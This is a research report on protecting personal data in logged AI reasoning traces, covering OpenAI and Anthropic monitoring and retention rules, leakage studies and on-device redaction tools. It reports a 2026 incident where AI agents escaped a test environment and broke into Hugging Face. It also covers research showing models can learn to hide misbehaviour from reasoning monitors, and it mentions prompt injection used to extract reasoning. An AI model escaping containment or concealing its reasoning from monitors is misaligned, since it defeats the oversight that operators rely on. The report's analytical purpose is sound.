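# Redaction, hashing and differential privacy in the logging of AI reasoning

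## What is a reasoning log, and who could read it?

A reasoning trace is the text an AI model writes while it works towards an answer. Developers also call it the model's chain of thought. A reasoning log is a stored collection of these traces and their metadata, such as account numbers and times. The operator is the organisation that runs the model, writes the log and controls the software that protects it.

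Reasoning logs contain personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identifiable person, including what a reader can infer about them. Users put personal data into their requests, and the model repeats it in its reasoning and draws conclusions from it. Three safeguards could protect these people. Redaction deletes personal data or replaces it with a placeholder such as [NAME]. Hashing replaces an identifier with a fixed-length code computed from it, which can feasibly be reversed only by guessing the original. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change a published result, usually by adding random noise to the figures. Most of the published evidence on all three concerns users' prompts and conversations, and there is much less on reasoning traces.

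### Why developers read traces

A monitor is a person or an automated classifier that reads traces to find misbehaviour or misuse. The argument for using one is that a model's reasoning often reveals intentions that its actions and final answer do not. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments, and compared monitors that saw the reasoning with monitors that saw only actions and outputs. The monitors that saw the reasoning did substantially better in almost every setting. They did poorly on one task about sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and OpenAI warned that results from constructed tests may not carry over to real misbehaviour.

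Training partly explains why reasoning traces are useful to monitors. OpenAI says that reinforcement learning rewards a good final answer without penalizing the reasoning, so the model comes to treat the trace as "a private space where it can think whatever it wants". This also puts users' privacy at risk. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models the profiles of invented users and found that the traces repeated sensitive details from the prompt, even when they had instructed the models to use placeholders. The text most useful to a monitor therefore also contains users' unredacted details.

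### What OpenAI and Anthropic record

In July 2026, AI agents escaped their isolated environment during an OpenAI test of hacking skill and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had been monitoring chains of thought for some time, but mainly where its own staff used frontier models for coding. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI announced that it was expanding this monitoring "with the goal of covering all workloads where the model is connected to tools", meaning anything the model can operate, such as a browser or a command line. The expanded programme covers reinforcement learning training and evaluations of frontier models as well as internal coding. Its monitors check the available reasoning, the tool actions and the sequence of events for signs of deception, data theft, sabotage and similar behaviour. Fortune (2026) also reported the closer monitoring.

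OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging a concern. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and if the people paged cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated afterwards that this system would have caught the early signs more than a day before the breach.

An alert of this kind needs the trace for minutes, but the investigation needed it for much longer. OpenAI reviewed traces from a training run and found that the model's probing of infrastructure it should not have touched became more frequent during training. METR (2026), an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, also read transcripts and published quotations from the agents' reasoning. None of this would have been possible if OpenAI had deleted the traces once the monitors had passed them. OpenAI's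 monitoring plan gives exact response times but no period after which OpenAI deletes a trace.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also began with internal use. The contents list of its February 2026 Risk Report includes automatic "offline" monitoring of how its staff use Claude Code, its coding agent. An offline monitor reads the record afterwards. According to a summary on the blog ai.rud.is (2026), the August edition describes a monitor running on Claude Opus 4.6 that covers every completion with extended thinking (Anthropic's name for visible reasoning) from the common agent set-ups. At the end of August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

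Both companies give the most detail about how they monitor their own workloads. For customer workloads, they mainly publish retention rules, which have changed several times in 2026.

Anthropic already kept the inputs and outputs of its consumer plans, but some business customers had zero data retention, an agreement under which the operator stores no prompts or responses once it has processed a request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* ended zero data retention for its most capable models from June 9, 2026, and set a 30-day retention period. The company explained that some attacks show up only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. Anthropic deletes the data automatically after 30 days unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

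OpenAI, by contrast, kept zero data retention for eligible business customers, as it announced in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026). It also previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related interactions while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under the customer's encryption keys. OpenAI says its staff receive only the category and severity of an alert. As an exception, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review and legally required reporting. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compared OpenAI's policy with Anthropic's. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet published the technical details, so outsiders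 could not check the claim about what its staff see.

Anthropic then moved towards the same arrangement. In September, its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* described a system that stores the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account and sends alerts to the customer's own reviewers. In the meantime, Anthropic restored zero retention for eligible customers. By late November, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) that Anthropic's system was in beta and that OpenAI had been rolling out Private Safety Processing since September. It also reported that OpenAI had started a closed alpha test of Private Inference, which processes requests inside isolated hardware.

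Neither company's retention notice lists reasoning separately. Anthropic's covers "prompts" and "outputs", and OpenAI's covers "prompts or model responses". Green and colleagues treat the reasoning trace as an additional part of the output, which would make the same retention periods apply to it, but this isn't explicit in either notice.

### One trace from device to publication

Take an invented user. Dana Reyes is a baker in a small town. She asks an assistant to draft a letter to her employer about leave for dialysis, and she includes her contact details for the letterhead. Before it writes the letter, the model produces a trace along these lines:

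> The user is Dana Reyes, a baker in a small town. She needs leave for dialysis, which is usually three sessions a week of about four hours each, so she will probably miss part of three working days every week, with no clear end date. The letter should ask for a regular schedule and keep the medical detail short. Her contact details are dana.reyes@example.com and +1 415 555 0142.

Her name, email address and phone number are direct identifiers, which identify a person on their own. "Baker", "small town" and "dialysis" are quasi-identifiers, which identify a person only in combination with other details. A small town may have only one baker on dialysis, and her neighbours would know who she is. The estimate of her absences is a different kind of information, because Reyes never typed it. It may appear only in the trace and not in the finished letter, and it is probably the sentence she would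 least like her employer to see.

The trace and the data around it pass through five points.

| Point | What is there | Which safeguard acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reyes's device | Her request as she typed it | Redaction, before anything leaves the device |
| The operator's server | The request as it arrived, the trace, the letter | None of the three while the model is working |
| The stored log | The trace and its metadata | Hashing of the account number and other identifiers |
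| The analytics system | Her conversation, as one record among many | Differential privacy, in computing the results |
| Publication | Counts, charts and summaries | The limit set by differential privacy still holds |

Redaction on the device happens before the trace exists, so it can only change what the model receives. It can turn Reyes's email address into [EMAIL], and the model will then reason about [EMAIL]. But it has to leave in the word "dialysis", because that is what the letter concerns, and from that word the model can infer the absences again on the server. An operator can run a second redaction pass over the trace before saving it, but Reyes then depends on the operator's software, which she cannot inspect, instead of her own device.

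On the server, the model has to work on readable text, and a live monitor reads the same text. Anyone who controls the machine at that moment could copy the text. OpenAI's Private Inference uses hardware to try to prevent this.

Hashing the email address in a stored log lets the operator see that two traces belong to the same account without displaying the address. This works well on a field that holds only an identifier, but it doesn't protect the sentence about dialysis unless another program first finds the identifying words in it. Anthropic already hashes similar material. For customers with zero retention who turn on prompt caching, it temporarily stores hashed representations of prompts so that its servers can save time by recognising prompts they have already processed.

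The analytics system turns many conversations into a few findings. Anthropic's tool for this is Clio. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that Clio extracts general patterns, leaves out private details and applies minimum aggregation thresholds, so that each finding represents enough different users. Differential privacy would replace these thresholds with a mathematical limit or add one to them. Its protection covers only figures computed under that limit, so it does not protect a person whose trace is published word for word, as the agents' reasoning was in METR's report.

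### Who could read it

**Outside attackers** can break into the storage, steal a customer's login, or get the model to reveal its reasoning. Green and colleagues extracted reasoning with a simple prompt injection, an instruction slipped into the text that the model processes. *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts*, a paper on teaching models to keep personal data out of their reasoning, adds that software agents may log their traces or pass them between components. Attackers could steal any of these copies.

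**The operator's staff** can reach a log most easily. By default, Anthropic lets no employee read the conversations it retains under the 30-day rule. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled path, for instance after an automated flag, and the system records each access in a log they cannot alter. In September 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI had hired hundreds of contractors to read and rate real ChatGPT conversations. According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, a filter first removes names, addresses, emails and phone numbers, but OpenAI conceded that it can miss unusual identifying details, particularly in short conversations. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* adds that reviewers get a summary of the user's "memories", potentially including a location. These reports concern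 conversations, not reasoning traces, but a filter of this kind would leave Reyes's trade and illness in the text, and the summary might reveal the town.

**Courts and governments** can demand data the operator holds. Anthropic publishes reports every six months on government requests, which may seek the content of conversations, other account records or emergency disclosure. A court can also order an operator to keep data it would otherwise delete.

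**Readers of published statistics** see only the final output, but there may be many of them and some may know Reyes. A summary about bakers arranging leave around dialysis might identify Reyes to them, while one about "employees asking for medical leave" would not. This readership is growing. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* describes a 2026 pilot in which research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations, receiving aggregate findings but never the raw transcripts.

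**The operator itself** differs from its staff as a reader because it writes the access rules that restrain them. It can also change its rules, as Anthropic did with its retention terms twice between June and September 2026. The operator also holds any information that links a record to a person. Anthropic runs a second version of Clio for safety work, and a small number of authorised staff can trace its results to individual accounts. Monitoring for misuse more or less requires this, because an operator has to identify an account before it can suspend it.

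Customer-controlled storage moves some of this power from the operator to the customer. That clearly benefits a bank guarding its secrets. But Reyes might object, because if she writes from a work account, the customer is her employer, and the trace containing the estimate of her absences is now stored in her employer's cloud.

### Who has proposed these safeguards for reasoning logs

Very few people have proposed ways to protect private information in reasoning logs, and their proposals lack detail. *Privacy-Preserving Structured Logging Architecture for Semantic Artifacts in Machine Learning Inference Systems*, an anonymous disclosure, comes closest to a full design. It covers the reasoning that language models produce inside recommendation systems. The design splits each chain of reasoning into fields by sensitivity, from plain numbers up to the raw text. One layer of software looks for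 explicit identifiers by pattern matching, and another uses a dictionary to look for sensitive subjects. The system then replaces sensitive sentences with "category-level abstractions", so a mention of a user's dialysis might become "a health condition". The raw text goes into restricted storage with an expiry date. A pseudonymised user identifier, which could be a hash, lets the operator find and delete one person's records. The abstract reports no test of the design and doesn't mention differential privacy.

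*Chain-of-Thought Privacy* (Yildirim, 2026), a two-minute blog post for engineers, recommends keeping detailed reasoning "in internal logs for audit purposes only" and using "redaction rules to remove identifiers and sensitive details". *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* argues against relying on redaction after the reasoning is written, and instead proposes training the model not to write those details down.

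Differential privacy has stronger backing, but for data other than reasoning traces. Two Google Research papers apply it to AI use. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* applies it to summaries of chatbot conversations, and *Toward provably private insights into AI use* combines it with isolated hardware to analyse how people use AI tools. Neither describes a system for storing or monitoring reasoning traces. There is also peer-reviewed work on logs in general. In *Proteus*, for example, Goutam, Kippen and colleagues (2026) designed a way to protect personal data in device logs that a company exports for outside analysis. Device logs consist mostly of short, structured entries, unlike reasoning traces, which are free prose about a person. Nobody appears to have published a tested design that applies all three safeguards to a log of reasoning traces.

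## How much personal data do reasoning traces contain, and can a model be trained to leave it out?

The surest way to keep personal data out of a reasoning log would be to use a model that never includes it in its reasoning. Several research groups have measured how much personal data current models' reasoning traces contain, and a few have tried to reduce it by changing the instructions, retraining the model or adjusting its internal state while it runs. Most of these groups studied open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because many developers of closed models don't release raw traces.

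### What ends up in a trace

Green and colleagues ran the most detailed test, on 13 models, eight of them reasoning models. They invented 20 people, each with a profile of 26 fields such as name, age and health conditions, and wrote eight scenarios, including restaurant and medical bookings. Combining every person, field and scenario gave 4,160 test items. In each, the model saw the whole profile and had to decide whether to share one field, using placeholders such as [AGE] in its reasoning. Another model, GPT-4o mini, then searched the trace and the answer for values from the profile.

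The reasoning models almost never used the placeholders. Seven of the eight used them in about 1% of their traces or fewer, and DeepSeek-R1, which used them most often, did so in about 5%. s1-32B included at least one real value in 19% of its traces, the closely related s1.1-32B in 78%, and each of the other six in about half.

To find out why, the researchers read 100 leaking traces by hand. They attributed about 75% of the leaks to what they call recollection, where the model notes that the question concerns the user's age, for example, and then states the age. In another 17% the model recalled several fields at once, and in 7% it referred to the user by name. Answers leaked for other reasons, most often because the model misjudged what the situation called for, so teaching a model better judgement about disclosure wouldn't necessarily prevent leaks in its traces.

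"About half" is not an estimate for everyday use, because a question about one field prompts the model to recall that field. In *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) tested conditions closer to everyday use. They gave six small models 2,062 real chatbot conversations from PEEP, a dataset that marks private details such as names and places, and told the models not to repeat those details in their reasoning or answers. Before any extra training, the leak rate ranged across models from about 80% to more than 99% in the traces, and from 3% to 49% in the answers. These figures cover only conversations that contain something private, so they do not give the share of all traces that contain personal data. But they suggest that when a user types something private, a small open model will usually copy it into its reasoning.

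A reasoning log can hold details about people who never used the system. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) gave models the invented records of three people, one of whom was logged in, and forbade them to disclose the other two people's data. The settings included a hospital portal, a tax office and a company's HR assistant. In 3% to 49% of complete replies, depending on the model, protected data appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. One model, Olmo 3 7B Think, reproduced protected records in up to 32% of replies to questions that had nothing to do with personal data.

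Models leak some kinds of personal data more often than others. Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Reasoning Traces*, tested six models, including the closed models o3 and Claude Opus, on 11 types of personal data. They did not have the closed models' own traces, so they asked every model to write out its steps in the reply. This raised the average share of runs with a leak from 52.3% to 86.3%. With the steps written out, models leaked credit card and social security numbers in 55% of runs, but names, sex, job titles and employers in 98%. The prompts asked for the data directly, which raises all of these rates. Even so, the ranking suggests that a model would be much more likely to leak the job title of someone like Dana Reyes, the baker on dialysis, than her card number.

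All of these studies count details that the model copied from its input, so they would mostly miss inferences such as Reyes's likely absences, which the model worked out for itself. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tests whether software agents combine fragments of information into a sensitive conclusion. With reasoning switched on, one model, GLM-5.1, leaked such conclusions in 82.7% of its final answers and 89.8% of its traces. Some conclusions appeared only in the trace.

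### Longer reasoning, summaries and spills

Green and colleagues also controlled how long three of the models reasoned, cutting the reasoning off at a set length and inserting a phrase such as "But, wait," if a model tried to finish early. Lengthening the reasoning from 175 to 1,050 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) raised the share of traces containing private data by about 12 percentage points, while the privacy score of the answers improved by about 10 points. The models had become more reluctant to share anything, and two of the three also withheld more of the data they should have given. An operator who checked only the answers would think privacy was improving, even though more of the logged traces contained private data. This may not hold for every model, since Ahrend and colleagues found that a larger reasoning budget increased leakage in some models and reduced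 it in others.

Some developers publish a summary of the reasoning instead of the raw trace, but this does not reliably remove secrets. In *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*, Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025) built 500 scenarios in which a model holds confidential information and a password. The model may reveal the information only to a user who gives the password, and it must never reveal the password itself. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash never leaked either one in its answers to ordinary requests without the password, but the password often appeared in the reasoning summaries that Google provides to developers. In one case, a user asked for a campfire story but had forgotten the password. The model declined, but the summary contained both the password and the story's title.

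Puerto and colleagues repeated the password test on Qwen 3 14B, an open model, and measured a leak rate of about 88% in the traces and about 0.1% in the answers. The model writes the password in its trace to check the rule about it. A password isn't necessarily personal data, but personal data probably leaks into traces for the same reason.

Storing only the answers doesn't fully avoid the problem either. Green and colleagues found that reasoning models sometimes continued reasoning inside the answer, in 5.6% of outputs on average and 26.4% for the worst model.

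### Attempts to stop it at the source

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to leave personal data out of its reasoning, but this can work badly, as Green and colleagues' placeholder instruction shows. Otroshi Shahreza got a similar result a year later with newer models. He added the sentence "Do not repeat any personal data in your reasoning either", and no model showed a significant reduction in leaks confined to its reasoning.

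Another option is to clean the trace before the model uses it. Green and colleagues stopped each model at the end of its reasoning, had GPT-4o mini replace every private value with a placeholder, and then let the model write its answer. Usefulness, measured by how often the models shared data the task properly required, fell by 8 points on average and by 10 to 15 points for five of the eight models. The privacy of the answers improved by only 3 points on average. The loss of usefulness occurs because the model reads the cleaned trace before it answers. Software that redacts a stored copy afterwards cannot affect the answer.

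*Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* compares prompting with training. The researchers listed kinds of personal data in a long system prompt and told the model to replace them with placeholders before reasoning. Separately, they fine-tuned the same models (trained them further) on 350 medical and financial questions, each paired with a trace that leaves the personal data out. They then measured what share of the tokens in each trace was personal data from the prompt, and had GPT-4o mini score the trace's privacy from 0 to 100.

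| Model | Personal data in trace, untreated | After prompting | After fine-tuning | Change in privacy score, prompting | Change in privacy score, fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 5.8% | 0.1% | +5.5 | +3.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 6.8% | 7.6% | 1.5% | +20.0 | +22.3 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 3.0% | 1.3% | 0.8% | +13.4 | +25.2 |
| Phi-4 | 12.1% | 2.5% | 1.3% | +14.4 | +5.8 |
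| QwQ-32B | 8.2% | 4.1% | below zero | +19.5 | +4.1 |

The paper concludes from the privacy scores that prompting is enough for models that follow instructions well, and that weaker models need training. But by token count, fine-tuning reduced personal data more than prompting did in all four models with usable figures. Under prompting, two models wrote slightly more personal data than before, even though their privacy scores rose. The fine-tuning figure for QwQ-32B must be an error, because the reported reduction is larger than the starting value. The token measure also divides by the length of the trace, so a model could improve its figure by writing more text around the same name. Usefulness, which GPT-4o mini also scored, fell by at most about 3 points out of 100.

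A method called SALT changes neither the prompt nor the model's weights. It works on activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes text. Batra, Tillman and colleagues (2025), in *SALT*, ran models on part of Green and colleagues' test set and recorded the final layer's activations at the last token of each prompt. They averaged these separately for items where the trace leaked and items where it didn't. Subtracting the second average from the first, and scaling the result to length one, gave a direction Ŝ that points towards leaking. When the model is in use, the method replaces the activation H with

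H′ = H + λŜ

where λ sets the strength of the push. A negative λ moves the model away from leaking. The researchers chose λ on a second part of the test set and measured the effect on the remaining 2,912 items.

SALT reduced the share of leaking traces from 72.7% to 59.5% for QwQ-32B, whose usefulness rose slightly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share fell from 38.5% to 31.6%, and usefulness dropped from 0.76 to 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. A third model, with 1.5 billion parameters, also leaked less, but it scored about 0.11 for usefulness with or without SALT, so its result is weak evidence of how SALT affects usefulness. Puerto and colleagues note that SALT may not work on other material, because the direction it uses came from the same kind of question as the final test.

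Puerto and colleagues' own method, Staged Decoding, achieved the largest gains. They reasoned that a privacy rule is one more instruction, and that models leak personal data because they ignore instructions while reasoning. So they trained models to follow general instructions about how to reason, using no privacy examples. They started from DeepSeek-R1's solutions to school maths problems and had another model rewrite each trace to follow an instruction about format, style or type of argument, such as using bullet points or imitating Albert Einstein or Jack Sparrow.

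Training on these examples made the model follow instructions better in its traces but worse in its answers. Puerto and colleagues therefore trained two adapters, small sets of extra weights that a program can load onto a model and remove. The first is active while the model writes its trace. The program then swaps in the second, which is best at following instructions in answers. The swap took about 13 milliseconds in their test.

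Training raised the combined privacy score, which is out of 100, by an average of about 22 points across the six models on the password test and 23 on the real conversations. Qwen 3 14B had the largest gain in the study, from 41.2 to 93.1 on the password test, while the smallest model's score fell by about 20 points on that test. Qwen 3 14B was also the most private model after training, but it still had a leak rate of about 14% in its traces of real conversations.

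The effect on performance varied by task. On a set of maths problems, all six models lost between 14 and 19 points of accuracy, with Qwen 3 8B falling from 41% to 23%. On the password test, four of the six became better at releasing the information to users who gave the right password. Ratings of replies to the real conversations mostly fell slightly, although Phi 4 14B dropped from 4.3 to 3.7 out of 5. Puerto and colleagues attribute part of the loss to their small training set and part to a known conflict between reasoning well and following instructions. They present the work as a demonstration that is not ready for use.

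SALT and both kinds of training require control of the model, so a user like Reyes can't apply any of them to a model that runs on someone else's server.

### Does this training make the reasoning less faithful?

Monitors rely on the trace being a faithful record of how the model reached its answer. Training a model on the text of its reasoning could make that record less faithful, because the model can satisfy the training either by no longer using a fact or by using it without writing it down. Rewards and training examples are based only on the text, so they don't distinguish between the two.

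This concern developed in 2025, and Puerto and colleagues cite two papers from that year. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues showed that using reinforcement learning to penalise misbehaviour that a monitor finds in the reasoning can teach a model to hide the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak and colleagues warned that pressure on the style and format of the reasoning might also make it less reliable for monitoring. OpenAI describes reinforcement learning that does not penalise the reasoning, which is consistent with these warnings. OpenAI and Anthropic both extended their monitoring in 2026, so they now depend more on traces being faithful.

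Puerto and colleagues reply that their training is different because it teaches the model to follow a user's explicit instructions, doesn't suppress any behaviour and doesn't involve a monitor. They also deliberately avoided reinforcement learning, and say it is an open question how much pressure training can put on a trace before the trace becomes less useful to monitors. Two other proposals would put direct pressure on the trace. *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* proposes, as a next step, reinforcement learning that penalises leaks in the reasoning, and Sam and colleagues suggest rewarding individual reasoning steps that leave secrets out.

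A broader defence of privacy training is that it changes only the wording. If a trace calls Reyes [NAME], its argument about her leave stays the same. Puerto and colleagues found some evidence for this when they repeated the trace-cleaning experiment on the real conversations. Cleaning the trace before the model answered hardly changed the ratings of the replies. Most conversations don't depend on the exact name or address. On the password test, where the exact secret matters, cleaning the trace lowered the usefulness of five of the six models by between 5 and 11 points.

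The defence is much weaker for facts that the model needs for its reasoning. The long prompt in *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* covers health information connected to an identifiable person, which would include Reyes's dialysis. A model that fully obeyed the prompt could not write down why she will miss three days a week. It would have to give her a vaguer letter or use the fact without recording it, in which case the trace would no longer explain the letter.

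Models can use facts that are missing from their traces. When Green and colleagues replaced the private values in the traces of QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, the answers were no more private, because both models took the values from the prompt instead. Removing private data from traces might also make leaks harder for a monitor to detect. In Otroshi Shahreza's experiments, Qwen3 32B was asked whether another person had a mental health diagnosis. It refused for 75% of those who had a psychiatric diagnosis and 25% of those who didn't, so the refusal itself revealed information. The trace showed the model checking the diagnosis before it refused. If training had removed the diagnosis from the trace, a monitor reading that one refusal would have had no sign that it depended on the diagnosis.

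The training data for Staged Decoding also raises doubt about whether the model's traces are faithful records of its reasoning. Each example pairs a rewritten trace with the answer that followed the original trace, so the model learns from reasoning that did not produce the answer beside it. This may be harmless if the rewriting changes only the style. The loss of accuracy in maths suggests that it changed more than that, but doesn't settle whether the traces are faithful, because a trace can contain worse reasoning and still be a faithful record.

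None of these papers tests the objection directly. Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts, SALT and Staged Decoding measure leakage and usefulness, but not whether a monitor still catches misbehaviour in the altered traces. A direct test would train one of two copies of a model to keep personal data out of its reasoning, give both copies the same opportunities to misbehave, and compare how often a monitor reading the traces notices. Until someone runs that test, an operator that depends on monitoring has a reason to leave the model's reasoning alone and remove personal data with separate software.

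## How does redaction on the user's device work?

Software on the user's device can redact a prompt before the operator receives it. It can't do the same for the reasoning trace when the model runs on the operator's server, as it does for most assistants.

### Three arrangements

One way around this limit is to run the model on the device as well. The device produces the trace, cleans it and sends only the cleaned copy to the log. This gives the user the most control, because the software can remove the model's inferences as well as the details the user typed. But a model small enough for a personal device is much less capable. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PAAC*, compared Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which runs in the cloud. With no privacy protection, the small model completed 49% of airline customer-service tasks and Gemini completed 89%.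 On 20 open-ended tasks from the GAIA test, the figures were 5% and 48%.

Alternatively, the model can stay on the server while the device replaces personal details in the prompt with placeholders before sending it. This is more reliable than telling the model to use placeholders, as Green and colleagues did, because a model that never receives Dana Reyes's name can't copy it into its trace. However, the device can clean only what passes through it, so if the assistant searches Reyes's mailbox from the server, the emails enter the trace uncleaned. The operator also knows which account sent the prompt.

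In the third arrangement, the server redacts the trace as it writes the log. This isn't on-device redaction, because the operator has already received the full text, but developers often describe the two together. OpenAI recommends its redaction model, Privacy Filter, both for masking text on the user's own machine and for "logging, and review pipelines". Triton AI, a service at the University of California San Diego, runs the same model on a server, so users have to send their text there before the model can redact it. *Redakto* (Saha, Röhr and Bießmann, 2026) describes a German tool whose public web version also receives the text before redacting it, although users can install the tool on their own hardware.

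### Finding the personal data

The simplest detectors use pattern rules. Email addresses consist of some characters, an @ sign and a domain name, so a short rule can find most of them. Many card numbers have 16 digits, the last of which is a check digit calculated from the others.

Rules work less well when the meaning of a detail depends on the words around it. *Prϵϵmpt* (Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 53, which is an age in "My age is 53 years" and part of an address in "I stay at 53 Broadway Street". A rule that hides every number would catch both, but it would also hide quantities the model needs. Names are harder still because they have no fixed format.

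A token classifier is a neural network that reads a text and uses context to give each token a label, such as "part of a name" or "not personal". OpenAI (2026) released Privacy Filter, a classifier of this kind, in April. OpenAI first trained it as an ordinary language model that predicts the next token. It then replaced the final layer with one that scores labels, and trained the model further on text with the personal data marked.

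OpenAI also let the model use context from both directions. A language model uses only the words before the current one, but in "442 222 47571 is my home landline number", the words that identify the digits as a phone number come after them. Each of Privacy Filter's eight layers can use up to 128 tokens on either side of the current one.

The model has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only about 50 million for each token. Each layer contains 128 small subnetworks, called experts, and uses four of them per token. This makes the model fast enough to run on a laptop or in a web browser.

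Privacy Filter looks for eight categories of data: the names of private people, their addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates that identify someone, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. It has no category for jobs, employers or health, so it should mark the name and contact details in Reyes's prompt but leave "baker", "small town" and "dialysis". OpenAI says it trained the model to prioritise personal identifiers and often to preserve context that isn't strongly linked to a person. Developers can change the categories only by retraining the model.

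The software also has to identify where each detail starts and stops. Privacy Filter uses a labelling scheme called BIOES, which stands for begin, inside, outside, end and single. If each word is one token, then in "Dana Reyes", "Dana" is labelled "begin name" and "Reyes" is labelled "end name". A middle name would be labelled "inside name", and "Dana" alone would be "single name". Tokens that aren't personal data are labelled "outside". Eight categories with four position labels each, plus "outside", make 33 labels, and the model gives every token a score for each one.

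Choosing the highest-scoring label for each token separately can produce nonsense. Suppose that Reyes's phone number consists of three tokens with these invented scores, and ignore the other labels:

| Token | Begin phone | Inside phone | End phone | Outside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 415 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 555 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 0142 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

Taking the highest-scoring label for each token gives "begin, outside, end", which would leave 555 in the text. That sequence is impossible, because a phone number that has begun must continue or end before anything else can start. Constrained Viterbi decoding is limited to possible sequences and selects the one with the highest total score. Here, "begin, inside, end" has the highest total, 3.0 + 1.8 + 3.0 = 7.8, so the software hides the whole number.

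A text of *T* tokens has 33<sup>*T*</sup> possible label sequences, which is too many to check one by one. The Viterbi algorithm moves through the text from left to right and keeps only the best sequence so far for each possible current label. At the end, it picks the best of these and traces it back to the start.

Developers can make the software redact more or less by adjusting six numbers that the decoder adds to the total when it moves between certain kinds of label. Lowering the number for staying "outside", for example, makes the software redact more. Software Mansion's *Interface*, a documentation page for mobile app developers, lists these settings but is inconsistent about the one for starting a redaction. It says that positive values generally encourage a move, but that negative values for this setting produce more redactions. If the general rule is right, a developer who follows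 the note on this setting will redact less than intended.

### Replacing it and restoring it

The simplest method is to replace each private detail with a fixed placeholder for its category. OpenAI's announcement includes an email from Maya Chen to a colleague, Jordan. Redaction replaces both names with [PRIVATE_PERSON], so a model that reads the result can't tell the sender from the recipient. It also hides the date of a product launch, although the model card defines a private date as one that identifies a private person.

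How much redaction affects a model's performance depends on the task. Saha and colleagues trained three models to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation, then tested them on redacted case documents. The models' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by at most 0.03. Names rarely affect the outcome of a case. But in *PAPILLON*, Li, Raghuram and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o mini on real chatbot prompts, including job applications and emails. An AI judge rated its replies at least as good as the original chatbot's for 88% of the full prompts but only 77% of the redacted ones.

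Numbered placeholders let the model tell people apart. One of Yuan and colleagues' test questions says that Clarence's granddaughter Emily is helping her brother Michael, and asks what Michael is to Clarence. If every name is replaced with [NAME], the question becomes "What is [NAME] to [NAME]?", which can't be answered. With numbered placeholders, the model can work out that [NAME_3] is the grandson of [NAME_1]. The software has to use the same placeholder for the same person every time, including in later messages.

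To restore the real values, the device keeps a table that matches each placeholder to the value it replaced. Reyes's table would match [NAME_1] to Dana Reyes and [EMAIL_1] to her email address. When the finished letter arrives, the device replaces each placeholder with its real value. Only her copy changes, so the trace and the letter on the server still contain placeholders. Restoration can fail if a model alters a placeholder, because the software then finds no match. The table is also a new store of personal data, which the device has to protect.

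A tool can also insert realistic substitutes, so that "Dana Reyes" becomes another plausible name. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (Sadani and Kumar, 2026) describes a version that runs entirely on the device. Privacy Filter finds the personal data, a small language model invents names, addresses and dates, and a simple program generates the other substitutes. At first, the language model replaced Chinese, Japanese and German names with "Alice Johnson", an example it had copied from its instructions. Sadani and Kumar fixed this by choosing examples in the same language as the input and varying them.

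The substitutes make the text more natural, which helps if someone later searches it or trains a model on it. But on a computer without a graphics processor, using substitutes took about 41 seconds per document, compared with under two seconds for placeholders. Substitutes also protected no additional data, because both methods used the same detector and missed the same details.

Yuan and colleagues prove that this limit applies to any method that first finds personal data and then changes only what it found. Recall is the share of the personal data present that a detector finds. If a text contains *n* sensitive details on average and the detector's recall is *r*, then

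average number of details left exposed ≥ (1 − *r*) × *n*

If a text contains ten private details and redaction catches 90% of them, an average of one gets through, however strong the encryption or noise applied to the rest.

### Preempt: encryption and noise

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues designed Preempt to avoid keeping a table. They object that a table grows with every prompt and that storing it makes it harder to respect a user's right to have data deleted. Preempt stores one secret key per user instead. It normally runs on the user's device, but an organisation can also run it for all its employees. If Reyes's employer did this, it could control the software that reads her prompt.

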